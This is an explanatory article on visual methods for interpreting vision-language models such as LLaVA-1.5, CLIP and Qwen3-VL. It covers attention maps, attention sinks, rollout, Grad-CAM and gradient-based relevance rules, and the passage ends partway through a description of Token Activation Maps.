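# Visual methods for explaining and comparing vision-language models

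## What is a vision-language model, and which parts of it can be shown in a picture?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a photograph; others describe an image in words or answer questions about it. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) defines a VLM as a function with learned parameters that takes visual and written input and returns an output such as a sentence, a score or a set of coordinates.

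Most current VLMs have billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters alone why a photograph led to a particular answer. Researchers therefore visualize parts of the computation with heatmaps over the photograph, plots of the vectors that represent images and captions, and grids of words that show what an inner layer encodes. These pictures help them find the cause of a wrong answer or see how models differ. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed studies from January 2020 to January 2024 on explaining models that combine several types of input. They found that most of the studies based their explanations on attention, a mechanism described below, and that the field had no agreed definition of a valid explanation.

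### One photograph and one question

Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) presented *LVLM-Interpret*, an interactive tool for looking inside VLMs, and tried it on LLaVA-1.5, an open model with about seven billion parameters. In one example, they showed the model a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt and asked, "What color is the man's shirt?" The model answered yellow.

LLaVA-1.5 takes the photograph at 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. For each patch, the model computes an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a piece of the input. Training tends to give similar embeddings to pieces with similar content.

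The patch embeddings then go through the image encoder, which has 24 layers in LLaVA-1.5, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all VLMs, and each of its layers takes in the whole set of vectors and returns an updated set. Within a layer, the vectors first exchange information through attention, then a small network transforms each vector separately. Attention runs in several parallel units called attention heads. For every vector, a head computes a set of weights that add up to 1 and mixes information from the other vectors in those proportions. A patch on the sleeve can take up information from patches on the collar this way, so after 24 layers its vector reflects much more than its own 14 × 14 pixels.

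A language model cannot use these vectors as they are. The connector, a small network between the two parts, converts them into vectors of the kind that the language model processes. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, replaced the single-layer connector of the first LLaVA with a two-layer one. This connector produces 576 visual tokens, a count that *Script* (2025), a paper on discarding superfluous visual tokens, also gives. A token is one unit in the sequence that a language model processes. In text, it is a word or a fragment of a word, and the question about the shirt is only about ten tokens long.

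The visual and text tokens then pass together through the 32 layers of the language model. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is that token's hidden state. For this one photograph, the visual tokens alone have 576 × 32 = 18,432 hidden states, so any single picture leaves out much of this information.

From the last hidden state the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. If v stands for the visual tokens and q for the question, the probability of a whole answer t₁ … tₙ is

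p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | v, q, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | v, q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

When the model generates "yellow", its input already includes "The man's shirt is". Someone explaining the answer therefore has to choose which token to explain. The probability of "yellow" at that point, compared with "blue" or "green", is more interesting than the probability of "is", which has more to do with grammar.

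### Three designs and their outputs

LLaVA-1.5 is a decoder-based VLM, in which a language model receives visual tokens alongside text tokens and generates an answer. Two older designs remain in use, and *A Survey of Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them by how they combine images and text.

A dual encoder has one encoder for images and another for texts, and compares only their final outputs. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) after training it on 400 million image-text pairs. Each encoder produces one embedding for its whole input, and the output is the cosine similarity of the two:

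s(image, text) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖),

where u is the image's embedding and w the text's. Training pushed this number up for pairs that belong together and down for all other pairings in the same batch. CLIP cannot answer the question about the shirt, but it can rank "a man in a yellow shirt" against "a man in a blue shirt". To get probabilities, it divides each similarity by a learned constant τ and applies the softmax function, so that caption k receives exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ). These probabilities depend on the list of captions. Add a third caption and the first two lose probability, although the photograph and their similarity to it have not changed. An explanation of CLIP is thus an explanation of a similarity, or of a ranking among captions that a person supplied.

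In a fusion encoder, image and text exchange information inside the encoder. *UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses an object detector to find regions in the image, describes each region by its visual features and seven numbers for position and size, and feeds regions and words into one transformer (a single stream). It uses the output at a special added token to compute a score between 0 and 1 for whether the sentence and image match. With further training on a specific task, it can produce other outputs, including answers to questions. The dual-stream model LXMERT first processes image and text in separate stacks of layers, then lets them interact. According to *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020), this rules out some of the interactions a single stream allows.

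The two older designs trade off speed against how thoroughly they combine image and text. CLIP's embeddings can be stored and reused for any later search, while a fusion encoder has to process every image-text pair afresh. But CLIP compares image and text only once, at the end, and Du and colleagues attribute its failures on some harder reasoning tasks to this shallow interaction.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer open family of decoder-based VLMs from Alibaba's Qwen team. These models have the same parts as LLaVA-1.5 (image encoder, two-layer connector, language model), but the connector merges each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring vectors into one visual token. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model weights, sets the patch size at 16 × 16 pixels, so one visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels. The number of tokens also grows with the size of the image,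 so a photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 visual tokens. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers, so visual information enters the language model at several points.

Alibaba Cloud released the weights of a successor, *Qwen3.5*, in February 2026. It has 60 layers and a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, according to NVIDIA (2026). Three-quarters of the layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary instead of a table of weights between tokens. Only the other 15 layers therefore provide an ordinary attention map.

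### What can be drawn

Five kinds of quantity lend themselves to a picture, and each answers a different question.

- Attention weights: from which tokens did this token take information, in this head and layer? An attention map colours each patch by its weight. In LVLM-Interpret the user can select "yellow" and see the weights over the photograph, or select a patch and see which words of the answer drew on it.
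- Contributions of input parts: which parts of the photograph and the question raised or lowered the score of this output? A relevance map shows them, and its computation runs backwards from the output to the input. For "yellow", Stan and colleagues found more relevance on the image than on the text. With a photograph of a garbage truck it was the other way round, and there LLaVA agreed that the door was open or that it was closed, depending on how they phrased the question.
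- Positions in embedding space: which images and texts does the model treat as alike? The two CLIP models in *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) produce embeddings of 512 and 768 numbers. A 2-D projection squeezes these into two coordinates, at the price of distorting some distances.
- Contents of inner layers: what information does this token hold at this depth? One method, the logit lens, takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and puts it through the final output step, as if the model ended there. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) shows the result for a bus as a grid, with the bus's visual tokens along one axis, the layers along the other and a word in each cell.
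- Changes in the output after an intervention: does the output depend on this part? Stan and colleagues recoloured the shirt purple and then green, and the model's answer changed to match.

The intervention is the most direct evidence of the five, since it shows a dependence instead of inferring one from weights or gradients. It also works inside a model. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), overwriting an object's visual tokens and their immediate neighbours, 33 tokens on average, made LLaVA-1.5 much worse at identifying the object. Overwriting 40 random tokens, or the 40 that a gradient method ranked highest, had less effect. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the result to three VLMs and to the task of locating the object. Without the object's tokens, the models lost some of their ability to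 name it and even more of their ability to locate it.

Some pictures appear to show the result of an intervention but only predict it. LVLM-Interpret, for example, draws a causal graph around the word "yellow" to find a small set of visual tokens that would change the answer if masked. It builds the graph from the last layer's attention weights, starting with the 50 visual tokens with the highest weights. A user still has to mask the tokens to test the prediction.

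### One output, one model, two models

A heatmap for "yellow" explains one output on one photograph, and it is easy to find a striking example and read too much into it. Showing that LLaVA-1.5 generally relies on the clothing itself when someone asks about its colour requires many photographs and a way to combine the results. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* that most methods for vision models explain one sample at a time, while patterns in a model's behaviour appear only over a large dataset.

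Comparing two models also requires a quantity that both have. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL both assign a probability to "yellow", so one can recolour the shirt and compare how far each probability falls. Their attention maps are harder to compare because their grids, layers and heads do not correspond. With CLIP, even the output is different in kind. The models' designs also affect every other picture.

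### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Suppose a heatmap for "yellow" highlights the shirt. It looks right because a person would have looked at the shirt too. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A heatmap that highlights the wall behind the man would be implausible, but it would be faithful if the model took its answer from the wall.

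Jacovi and Goldberg argue against relying on human judgement because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, although every heatmap they saw was false. They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since it simplifies what it explains, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

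Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they use proxies, such as hiding the highlighted region and measuring the effect. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps from medical VLMs with three checks. Two compared the heatmaps with regions that radiologists had marked, and the third hid the image piece by piece to see which pieces affected the output. Every VLM failed at least one check, whereas ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. A sensible-looking attention map also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the experiments of *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), models often gave high attention to the right evidence but still answered wrongly.

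### Who can draw these pictures

Attention weights, gradients and hidden states exist only inside the running model, so methods that use them need access to the model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). These are called white-box methods. Black-box methods need only outputs, so anyone who can send a photograph to a model can use them, for example by changing the colour of a shirt in the photograph and asking the same question again. Plots of embedding space fall between the two because they need embeddings, which some providers return without releasing the model.

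Outside researchers can therefore use most of the methods only on open-weight models. NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks* explains that developers can download and modify the trained parameters of such a model, whereas a proprietary model stays under its maker's control. Open-weight models can now be very large. Muse Spark, whose weights Meta released on October 15, 2026, takes images as well as text and has 816 billion parameters. It runs on two linked desktop computers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*. Much of the detailed work on inner layers still concerns LLaVA-1.5 and models of similar size, and outsiders can only use black-box tests to check whether those findings hold for a proprietary model.

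## What does an attention map show?

An attention map shows how much one token read from each patch of the image, in one attention head of one layer. To compute the weights, the head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Roughly, a token's query determines which tokens it reads, its key determines which tokens read it, and its value is the information they receive. If Q and K are tables with one query or key per row, each d numbers long, the attention weights are

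A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d).

The entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, a score that rises when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the vectors' number of dimensions, d. The softmax then turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for token i is the average of all the tokens' value vectors, weighted by row i of the result.

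In a decoder-based VLM, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens come before the question, so the question tokens can attend to the visual tokens but not vice versa.

To draw an attention map for LLaVA-1.5, a tool takes one text token's row of the attention matrix, keeps the 576 weights that belong to visual tokens, and lays them over the photograph as a coloured 24 × 24 grid. Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 heads, so a single token has 1,024 maps. When the model writes "is yellow", it predicts "yellow" from the position of "is". The row of "is" therefore shows the attention that went into the prediction, while the row of "yellow" shows the attention after the word was already there. If the colour scale runs from the smallest to the largest weight in each map, a head with 1% of its attention on the image looks as vivid as a head with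 80%.

### Finding a head worth looking at

Aflalo, Liu and colleagues (2022) presented *VL-InterpreT*, an interactive tool for browsing such maps and, to their knowledge, the first for models that combine images and text. They demonstrated it on KD-VLP, a fusion encoder in which image and text tokens can all attend to each other. Each head's matrix therefore splits into four blocks: text to text, image to image, and the two cross-modal blocks, text to image and image to text. Users can click on a word to see the patches it attended to, shown as a heatmap over the photograph, or click on a patch to see the words it attended to.

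A summary plot helps the user choose a head. It is a grid with one row per layer and one column per head, and each cell's colour shows a statistic such as the mean weight in the cross-modal blocks. An extra column shows each layer's average.

The photograph in the main case study shows a little girl running towards a man and a woman in a garden, and the model has to choose among four answers to a question about her. The head with the highest mean cross-modal attention was (11, 8), the eighth head of layer 11. In this head, the text token for the girl attended mainly to the patches that show her, and the word "plants" attended to patches of plants. From image to text, a patch of plants attended mostly to the word "plants" and a special classification token.

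Users can also define their own statistic. To find heads that connect the mention of a person with that person's location in the image, Aflalo and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the person's outline, drawn by a separate segmentation model, and the text token's attention weights on the image patches. The correlation averaged above 0.5 in the middle and later layers and below 0.1 in the early layers. Head (8, 9) scored particularly high. A score for every head is better evidence than one well-chosen heatmap, but the plot summarizes only one example at a time, and they left statistics over many examples to future work.

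They also used the maps to explain mistakes. For a question about the colour of someone's attire, the text token attended to patches of white feathers instead of the maroon dress, and the model answered "white". For another about olives, the token attended to a yellow vegetable in the same dish, and the model answered "yellow". The explanation is plausible, but nobody redirected the attention to the dress to see whether the answer would change, so the attention weights may have been a result of the confusion rather than its cause.

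### Many inputs in one plot

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the queries and keys from many inputs together, in one 2-D projection per head, to show what each head does in general. Since attention weights depend on dot products, a query should lie near the keys it attends to. With the raw vectors, they are often far apart because the queries form one cloud and the keys another.

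Two adjustments bring the query and key clouds together without changing any attention weight. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax output, so scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying all queries by a constant and dividing all keys by it leaves every dot product unchanged. After these adjustments, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.938 in the text model BERT. It averaged −0.873 and −0.884 in two versions of ViT, an image-only transformer of the kind many VLMs use as an image encoder. Closeness is therefore a good stand-in for attention, although the 2-D projection adds further distortion.

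The tool shows all 144 heads of such a model as a grid of small scatterplots. With artificial colour gradients as input, one ViT head grouped colourful patches by hue and another ordered black-and-white patches by brightness. Four heads in layers 1 and 2 linked each patch to its left, right, upper or lower neighbour, and similar heads in layers 3 and 4 covered the whole row or column. In another head, every patch attended only to itself. A heatmap from that head would show a single bright square wherever the user clicked, regardless of what was in the photograph.

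The plots for the larger-patch version of ViT included only ten images per head, so these patterns are leads to follow up more than measurements. One expert Yeh and colleagues interviewed liked the shapes but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The plots also omit the value vectors, which carry the information that passes from token to token.

### Tracing attention back to the input

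In maps from later layers, a bright square over the collar does not necessarily mean that the collar's pixels mattered, because the patches have already exchanged so much information. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout as a way to follow the weights back to the input.

A transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector that came in, so each token keeps some of its earlier content. Rollout assumes that the old and the new contribute half each. It averages the attention matrices of a layer's heads into one matrix W, mixes this with the identity matrix I (in which each token reads only itself), and multiplies the results for all L layers:

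Aₗ = ½Wₗ + ½I,  R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁.

Row i of R estimates how much of each input token reaches position i by the final layer, summed over all paths through the layers.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a small six-layer text model that had to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the word that should matter is "key". They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared this ranking with the attention weights. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage was smaller on a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences. For that model, they compared the weights with gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input), and the last-layer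 correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout suits decoder-based VLMs less well. Abnar and Zuidema warned that early tokens would receive too much weight in a decoder, because all later tokens can attend to them. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative decoder, and the result had large artefacts at the last two image patches. Rollout also does not use the output scores, so it cannot separate what favours "yellow" from what favours "blue".

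In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) show that every row of the rollout matrix R differs from the average row by less than the largest total difference between any two rows. When that largest difference is small, all tokens have nearly the same rollout map. In the transformers they trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. They did not test VLMs, but if the same happens there, the maps for "yellow" and "man" will look alike even where the model handled the two words differently. Biccari and colleagues use rollout only to describe how attention spreads, because rollout leaves out the value vectors, the normalization steps and the small networks between attention layers.

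### What averaging hides

Rollout averages over heads, as do people who want one picture instead of 1,024. Averaging can nearly erase a region that only one head attends to strongly. Suppose that one of a layer's 32 heads puts 60% of its weight on the shirt, and the other 31 each put 1% there and 30% on a patch of wall. In the average, the shirt gets about 3% of the weight and the wall about 29%.

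Attention maps also differ between layers. *SAGE* (2026) compares a VLM's attention maps for three prompts about an image. Attention varied with the prompt in the middle layers but concentrated on nearly the same regions in the early and final layers.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measures this in ten recent VLMs using V*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, with a box around each object. In the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, the visual token that received the most attention from the question was inside the box in 80% of images. In layer 30 of 36, it was never inside the box, because a few other tokens, unrelated to the question, received far more attention.

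### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives high attention although its content does not matter to the output. Researchers first described sinks in language models, where the first token is often the sink. Yeh and colleagues found that many heads in GPT-2 directed most of their attention to the first token. They cite an earlier suggestion that this token serves as a null position when the pattern a head responds to is absent. The attention weights in a row must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to the head.

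Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, studied the same behaviour in visual tokens. In the maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B, certain patches lit up whether the selected word was "knife" or "cup". The hidden states of these tokens had extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two in which the start token of the underlying language model has its extreme values. Kang and colleagues therefore divided the larger of the two values by the root mean square of the whole vector and counted a token as a sink if the result was at least 20. By this measure, sinks appeared in layer 2 and persisted to the last layer.

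Kang and colleagues then blocked attention from the text tokens to the sinks. This had little effect on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are in an image, whereas blocking the same number of random visual tokens clearly lowered the score. They mention two weaknesses of the test. Setting attention weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and they chose new random tokens in each layer while the sinks stayed largely the same.

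Sinks lie mostly in the background, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because most visual tokens lie there too. In one image collection, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens. In another, the shares were 93.7% and 90.5%.

If the attention on sinks is wasted, moving it to other tokens might improve a model. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of it to the other visual tokens, in heads where most of the image attention already went to non-sinks. The F1 score of LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE rose from 85.9 to 86.5, and gains on other benchmarks and models were mostly small. When they did the same in all heads, the model stopped producing usable answers and scored zero. Heads evidently have different functions, which is another reason to distrust an average over them.

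### How a visual token becomes a sink

Kang and colleagues left open why only some visual tokens become sinks. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traced these tokens through LLaVA-1.5-7B. The tokens that would become sinks were already nearly identical across photographs when they entered the language model, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. In the second layer, the small network after attention turned their vectors to almost the same direction as the start token's. When these tokens were removed from the input, the average benchmark score stayed at 52.7, and the attention they would have received went to sinks in the text.

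Zhang and colleagues traced the effect to the keys. They counted a visual token as a sink if it lay outside the object's box and received at least 100 times the average attention per visual token. In Qwen3-VL, which uses about 3,300 visual tokens per image, such a token receives at least 3% of the attention on the image. Seven of the ten models had strong sinks. In all seven, the direction of their keys distinguished the sinks from other visual tokens. A sink's key pointed in the same direction as the key of the text sink (usually the first token of the prompt) after the average image key was subtracted from both. Measures based on the size of a token's vectors worked only in some model families.

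To test whether the direction causes the attention, they edited keys in four of the models. When they removed the text sink's direction from the keys of visual sinks, the sinks' share of the image attention fell to zero. Removing a random direction changed nothing. When they gave the text sink's key to eight random visual tokens, those eight received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image, compared with at most 9% when they used a random key of the same length.

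The language model strongly affects whether sinks appear. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and visual sinks receive 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. The table gives results for six of the models Zhang and colleagues tested. The first column of numbers refers to the layer where sinks are strongest, and the last two show how the attention map changed when the team edited the sinks' keys throughout the model.

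| Model | Language model | Sinks' share of image attention | Most-read visual token on the object, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 66% | 0% of images | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 73% | 0% | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 24% | 0% | 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 76% | 0% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 2% | 59% | no edit needed |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 63% | 1% | 0% |

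In the first four models, the attention went back to the text sink. The object gained none, but it was no longer outranked. Accuracy changed by at most three points, but the difference between the original and cleaned maps matters a great deal to software that relies on them. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B zoom in on the region that received the most attention when the model became uncertain. The crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and in 10% with the cleaned one.

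Gemma-4 behaves differently. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, and the text sink is too far from the question. Some visual tokens act as sinks instead, but their values are of ordinary size and the model uses them. Editing their keys changed the output and did not clean up the attention map.

### Do sinks carry information?

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan et al., 2025) argues that some attention sinks are useful. It distinguishes sinks that arise in the language model from those that originate in the image encoder, where three to five tokens per image have unusually long vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an ordinary visual token received 0.15% of the attention on average, a language-model sink 1.27% and an encoder sink 1.13%. When Luo and colleagues decoded the encoder sinks of 300 cat photographs into words, the words were much more closely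 related to cats than the words decoded from other visual tokens. A model did well on questions about a simple image as a whole when it received only the encoder sinks, but it did better on questions about details of a complex image when these sinks were left out.

Fan and colleagues conclude instead that encoder sinks are redundant placeholders. They found that the average encoder sink barely changed across 1,000 photographs, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and that removing these tokens did no harm. These results don't quite rule out Luo and colleagues' view that the sinks summarize the image. Vectors this similar can still differ in small ways that a language model can use, and removing a summary may do no harm when hundreds of other tokens contain the same information. Fan and colleagues also report that the language model largely ignores encoder sinks, whereas Luo and colleagues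 found that the same model gives them about seven times the usual attention. The two groups used different thresholds for what counts as a sink, which may explain part of the gap.

### A weight is not an effect

Token i receives token j's value vector multiplied by its attention weight. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.05, half as much as a token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2, but an attention map would show the first token as ten times as important. Sinks are roughly like the first token. In the four models whose sinks Zhang and colleagues could remove, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the image attention at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of what attention passed on.

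Multiplying each weight by its value vector corrects this error but doesn't measure the effect on the answer, because two large contributions can cancel each other and later layers can discard what an earlier one passed on. The formula for A also doesn't include the score of "yellow". The same row of weights can lead to "yellow" or "blue", depending on the value vectors and what the rest of the model does with them.

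## How is an answer traced back to parts of the image?

To find out which patches favoured "yellow" over "blue", researchers start from the score of "yellow". Attention weights alone cannot show this. If researchers have the model's weights, they can use gradients to trace the score back to the image. Otherwise, they can alter the photograph and measure how the output changes.

### Grad-CAM

Gradients measure how strongly a score responds to small changes, including changes inside the model. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients to explain convolutional networks, the image models that were standard before transformers. A layer of such a network outputs a stack of grids (feature maps), and each grid records where in the image one kind of pattern occurs. For an output score y, Grad-CAM gives each feature map Fₖ a weight, the average gradient over its Z cells,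 and adds up the maps in these proportions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Fₖ (summed over all cells),  map = max(0, Σₖ αₖFₖ).

The maximum removes regions that lower y, which often belong to other objects. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat and the map for "boxer" highlighted the dog. The score y can be any output with a gradient, so Selvaraju and colleagues also made maps for captions and for answers to questions about images. The maps were coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in two common networks, so they could locate the cat but not show that its stripes mattered. To recover this detail, the researchers multiplied each map by a finer one based on gradients at individual pixels.

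Grad-CAM uses a single layer near the end of the network and assumes that each cell in that layer still represents one place in the image. This is reasonable for a convolutional network. In a transformer, however, the patches exchange information in every layer, so a method has to track where each token's content came from.

### Relevance rules for transformers

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) traces an answer back to parts of the image by adding gradients to attention rollout, which tracks attention layer by layer. Its rules cover self-attention, in which tokens of one kind attend to each other, and cross-attention, in which text tokens attend to image tokens or the reverse. The dual-stream model LXMERT has both.

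The method keeps four tables. Rₜₜ records how relevant each input text token is to each text token at the current layer, and Rₜᵢ records how relevant each input image token is to each text token. Rᵢᵢ and Rᵢₜ do the same for the image tokens. Before the first layer, every token contains only its own content, so the tables within a modality are identity matrices and the tables between modalities contain only zeros:

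Rₜₜ = I, Rᵢᵢ = I, Rₜᵢ = 0, Rᵢₜ = 0.

At each attention layer, the method takes every head's attention matrix A and computes the gradient of the output score with respect to it, G = ∂y/∂A. It multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, replaces negative products with zero, and averages over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of (G ⊙ A)⁺.

Each product is a rough estimate of how much y would fall if that attention weight dropped to zero. Suppose that, in one head, the position that predicts "yellow" has an attention weight of 0.7 on a patch of wall and 0.3 on a patch of shirt. The gradients are −0.2 and 0.9, so more attention to the wall would lower the score of "yellow" and more attention to the shirt would raise it. The products are −0.14 and 0.27, which become 0 and 0.27 after negative values are set to zero. A relevance map therefore highlights the shirt, whereas an attention map would highlight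 the wall. If the products in a second head are 0.04 and 0.03, the averages across the two heads are 0.02 for the wall and 0.15 for the shirt.

The tables then need updating. When text tokens read other text tokens, the rules are

Rₜₜ ← Rₜₜ + ĀRₜₜ,  Rₜᵢ ← Rₜᵢ + ĀRₜᵢ.

As in rollout, the old table stays in the sum because each token keeps some of its earlier content. Multiplying by the old table accounts for the information tokens received in earlier layers. The second rule is needed because when one word attends to another, it also receives any image information the other word already contains.

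When text tokens read image tokens through cross-attention, the rules become

Rₜᵢ ← Rₜᵢ + NₜₜᵀĀNᵢᵢ,  Rₜₜ ← Rₜₜ + ĀRᵢₜ.

Here Nₜₜ and Nᵢᵢ are normalized versions of Rₜₜ and Rᵢᵢ. The method computes them by subtracting the identity matrix, dividing each row by its sum and adding the identity matrix back. Multiplying by gradients makes the entries of Ā small, so without this step a token's own content would far outweigh what it had taken up from other tokens. The same rules apply with text and image swapped.

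LXMERT predicts the answer from a special classification token at the start of the text. That token's row in Rₜᵢ is the relevance map over the image, and its row in Rₜₜ gives the relevance of each word of the question.

Single-stream models and decoder-based VLMs need only one table, R, and one update rule, R ← R + ĀR, because their image and text tokens form a single sequence. To explain the output "yellow" in a decoder-based VLM, one takes the row of R for the position that predicts it and keeps the entries for the visual tokens.

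Suppose there is a second layer, and that in layer 1 the shirt patch took up information from the wall patch, with an entry of 0.5 in Ā. The shirt patch's row in R is then 0.5 for the wall and 1 for the shirt. In layer 2, the position that predicts "yellow" has entries of 0 for the wall patch and 0.27 for the shirt patch, so its row becomes 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.135 for the wall and 0.27 for the shirt. The multiplication gives the wall some relevance because some of its information reached the answer through the shirt patch.

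### Where the relevance rules go wrong

Replacing negative products with zero hides evidence against the answer, because a patch that made "yellow" less likely then looks the same as a patch that made no difference.

Each gradient also measures the effect of changing one attention weight alone, although the weights in a row must add up to 1. Suppose both gradients in the example were higher by 1, at 0.8 and 1.9. Shifting a little attention from the wall to the shirt would help "yellow" as much as before, but the products would be 0.56 and 0.57, so the two patches would look almost equally relevant.

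Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, objected that the rules add old and new content without accounting for how much each affected the output. Attention changes a token a great deal in some layers and hardly matters in others. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with αR + βĀR, where α and β add up to 1. They set α by multiplying the token vectors before and after attention by their gradients and comparing the results. On a model they had built from CLIP's encoders, the original sum tended to scatter relevance over separate spots, while the weighted version produced more compact areas.

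Depth causes more trouble in current models. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) applied the original rules to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The resulting maps correlated negatively with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions when all layers were included, but positively when only the last 12 were used. Shen attributes the difference to noise from the early layers, which builds up as the rules carry it forward. People's attention is an imperfect standard because the model may use other evidence, but the result shows that the choice of layers can reverse the ranking of patches.

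### Answers of many words

Chefer and colleagues explained outputs such as a single answer chosen from a fixed list. A decoder-based VLM may instead write several sentences, and each token has its own probability, gradients and map. A map for "yellow" does little to explain why the model mentioned a shirt. Someone who wants a single map for the whole answer has to decide how much weight to give each token.

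GLIMPSE makes this decision with a formula. It first builds a relevance table for each answer token, using the rules above with two changes. Heads count for more if their attention falls where the gradients are positive, and layers count for more if their gradients are large or if they come late in the model. It then adds up the image maps of all answer tokens, giving token t the weight

βₜ = pₜaₜ / Σₖ pₖaₖ,

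where pₜ is the probability the model gave the token and aₜ is the token's average relevance to the words of the question. If "is" has a probability of 0.99 but a relevance of 0.1, and "yellow" has 0.9 and 0.4, then "yellow" gets 78% of the weight and "is" gets 22%.

In one of Shen's examples, a model was asked what some dishes contained, and its answer wrongly included noodles. The map for "noodles" highlighted an area with nothing like noodles in it, but this map had little influence on the combined map because the model had given the word a low probability. Maps of individual words are therefore more useful for finding invented objects, since the combined map gives less weight to words the model was unsure of. It would still give full weight to a wrong word the model was confident about.

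The map also depends heavily on the extra weight for late layers. When Shen removed it, the score for agreement with human attention fell from 1.01 to −0.21, where 0 is chance level. Shen reports the settings that performed best, so some of that agreement may come from tuning. GLIMPSE needs one backward pass for every generated token.

### Subtracting the maps of earlier words

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that maps for different words in an answer often look alike. In one caption, "plate" came before "fork", and the map for "fork" also highlighted much of the plate.

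Token Activation Map (TAM) scores each visual token without using gradients or attention weights. It takes the token's hidden state after the last layer and computes the score this state would give to the word in question, much like the logit lens. If fⱼ is the hidden state of visual token j and e is the word's vector in the model's output step, the score is max(0, fⱼ · e). The scores of all visual tokens form the raw map M.

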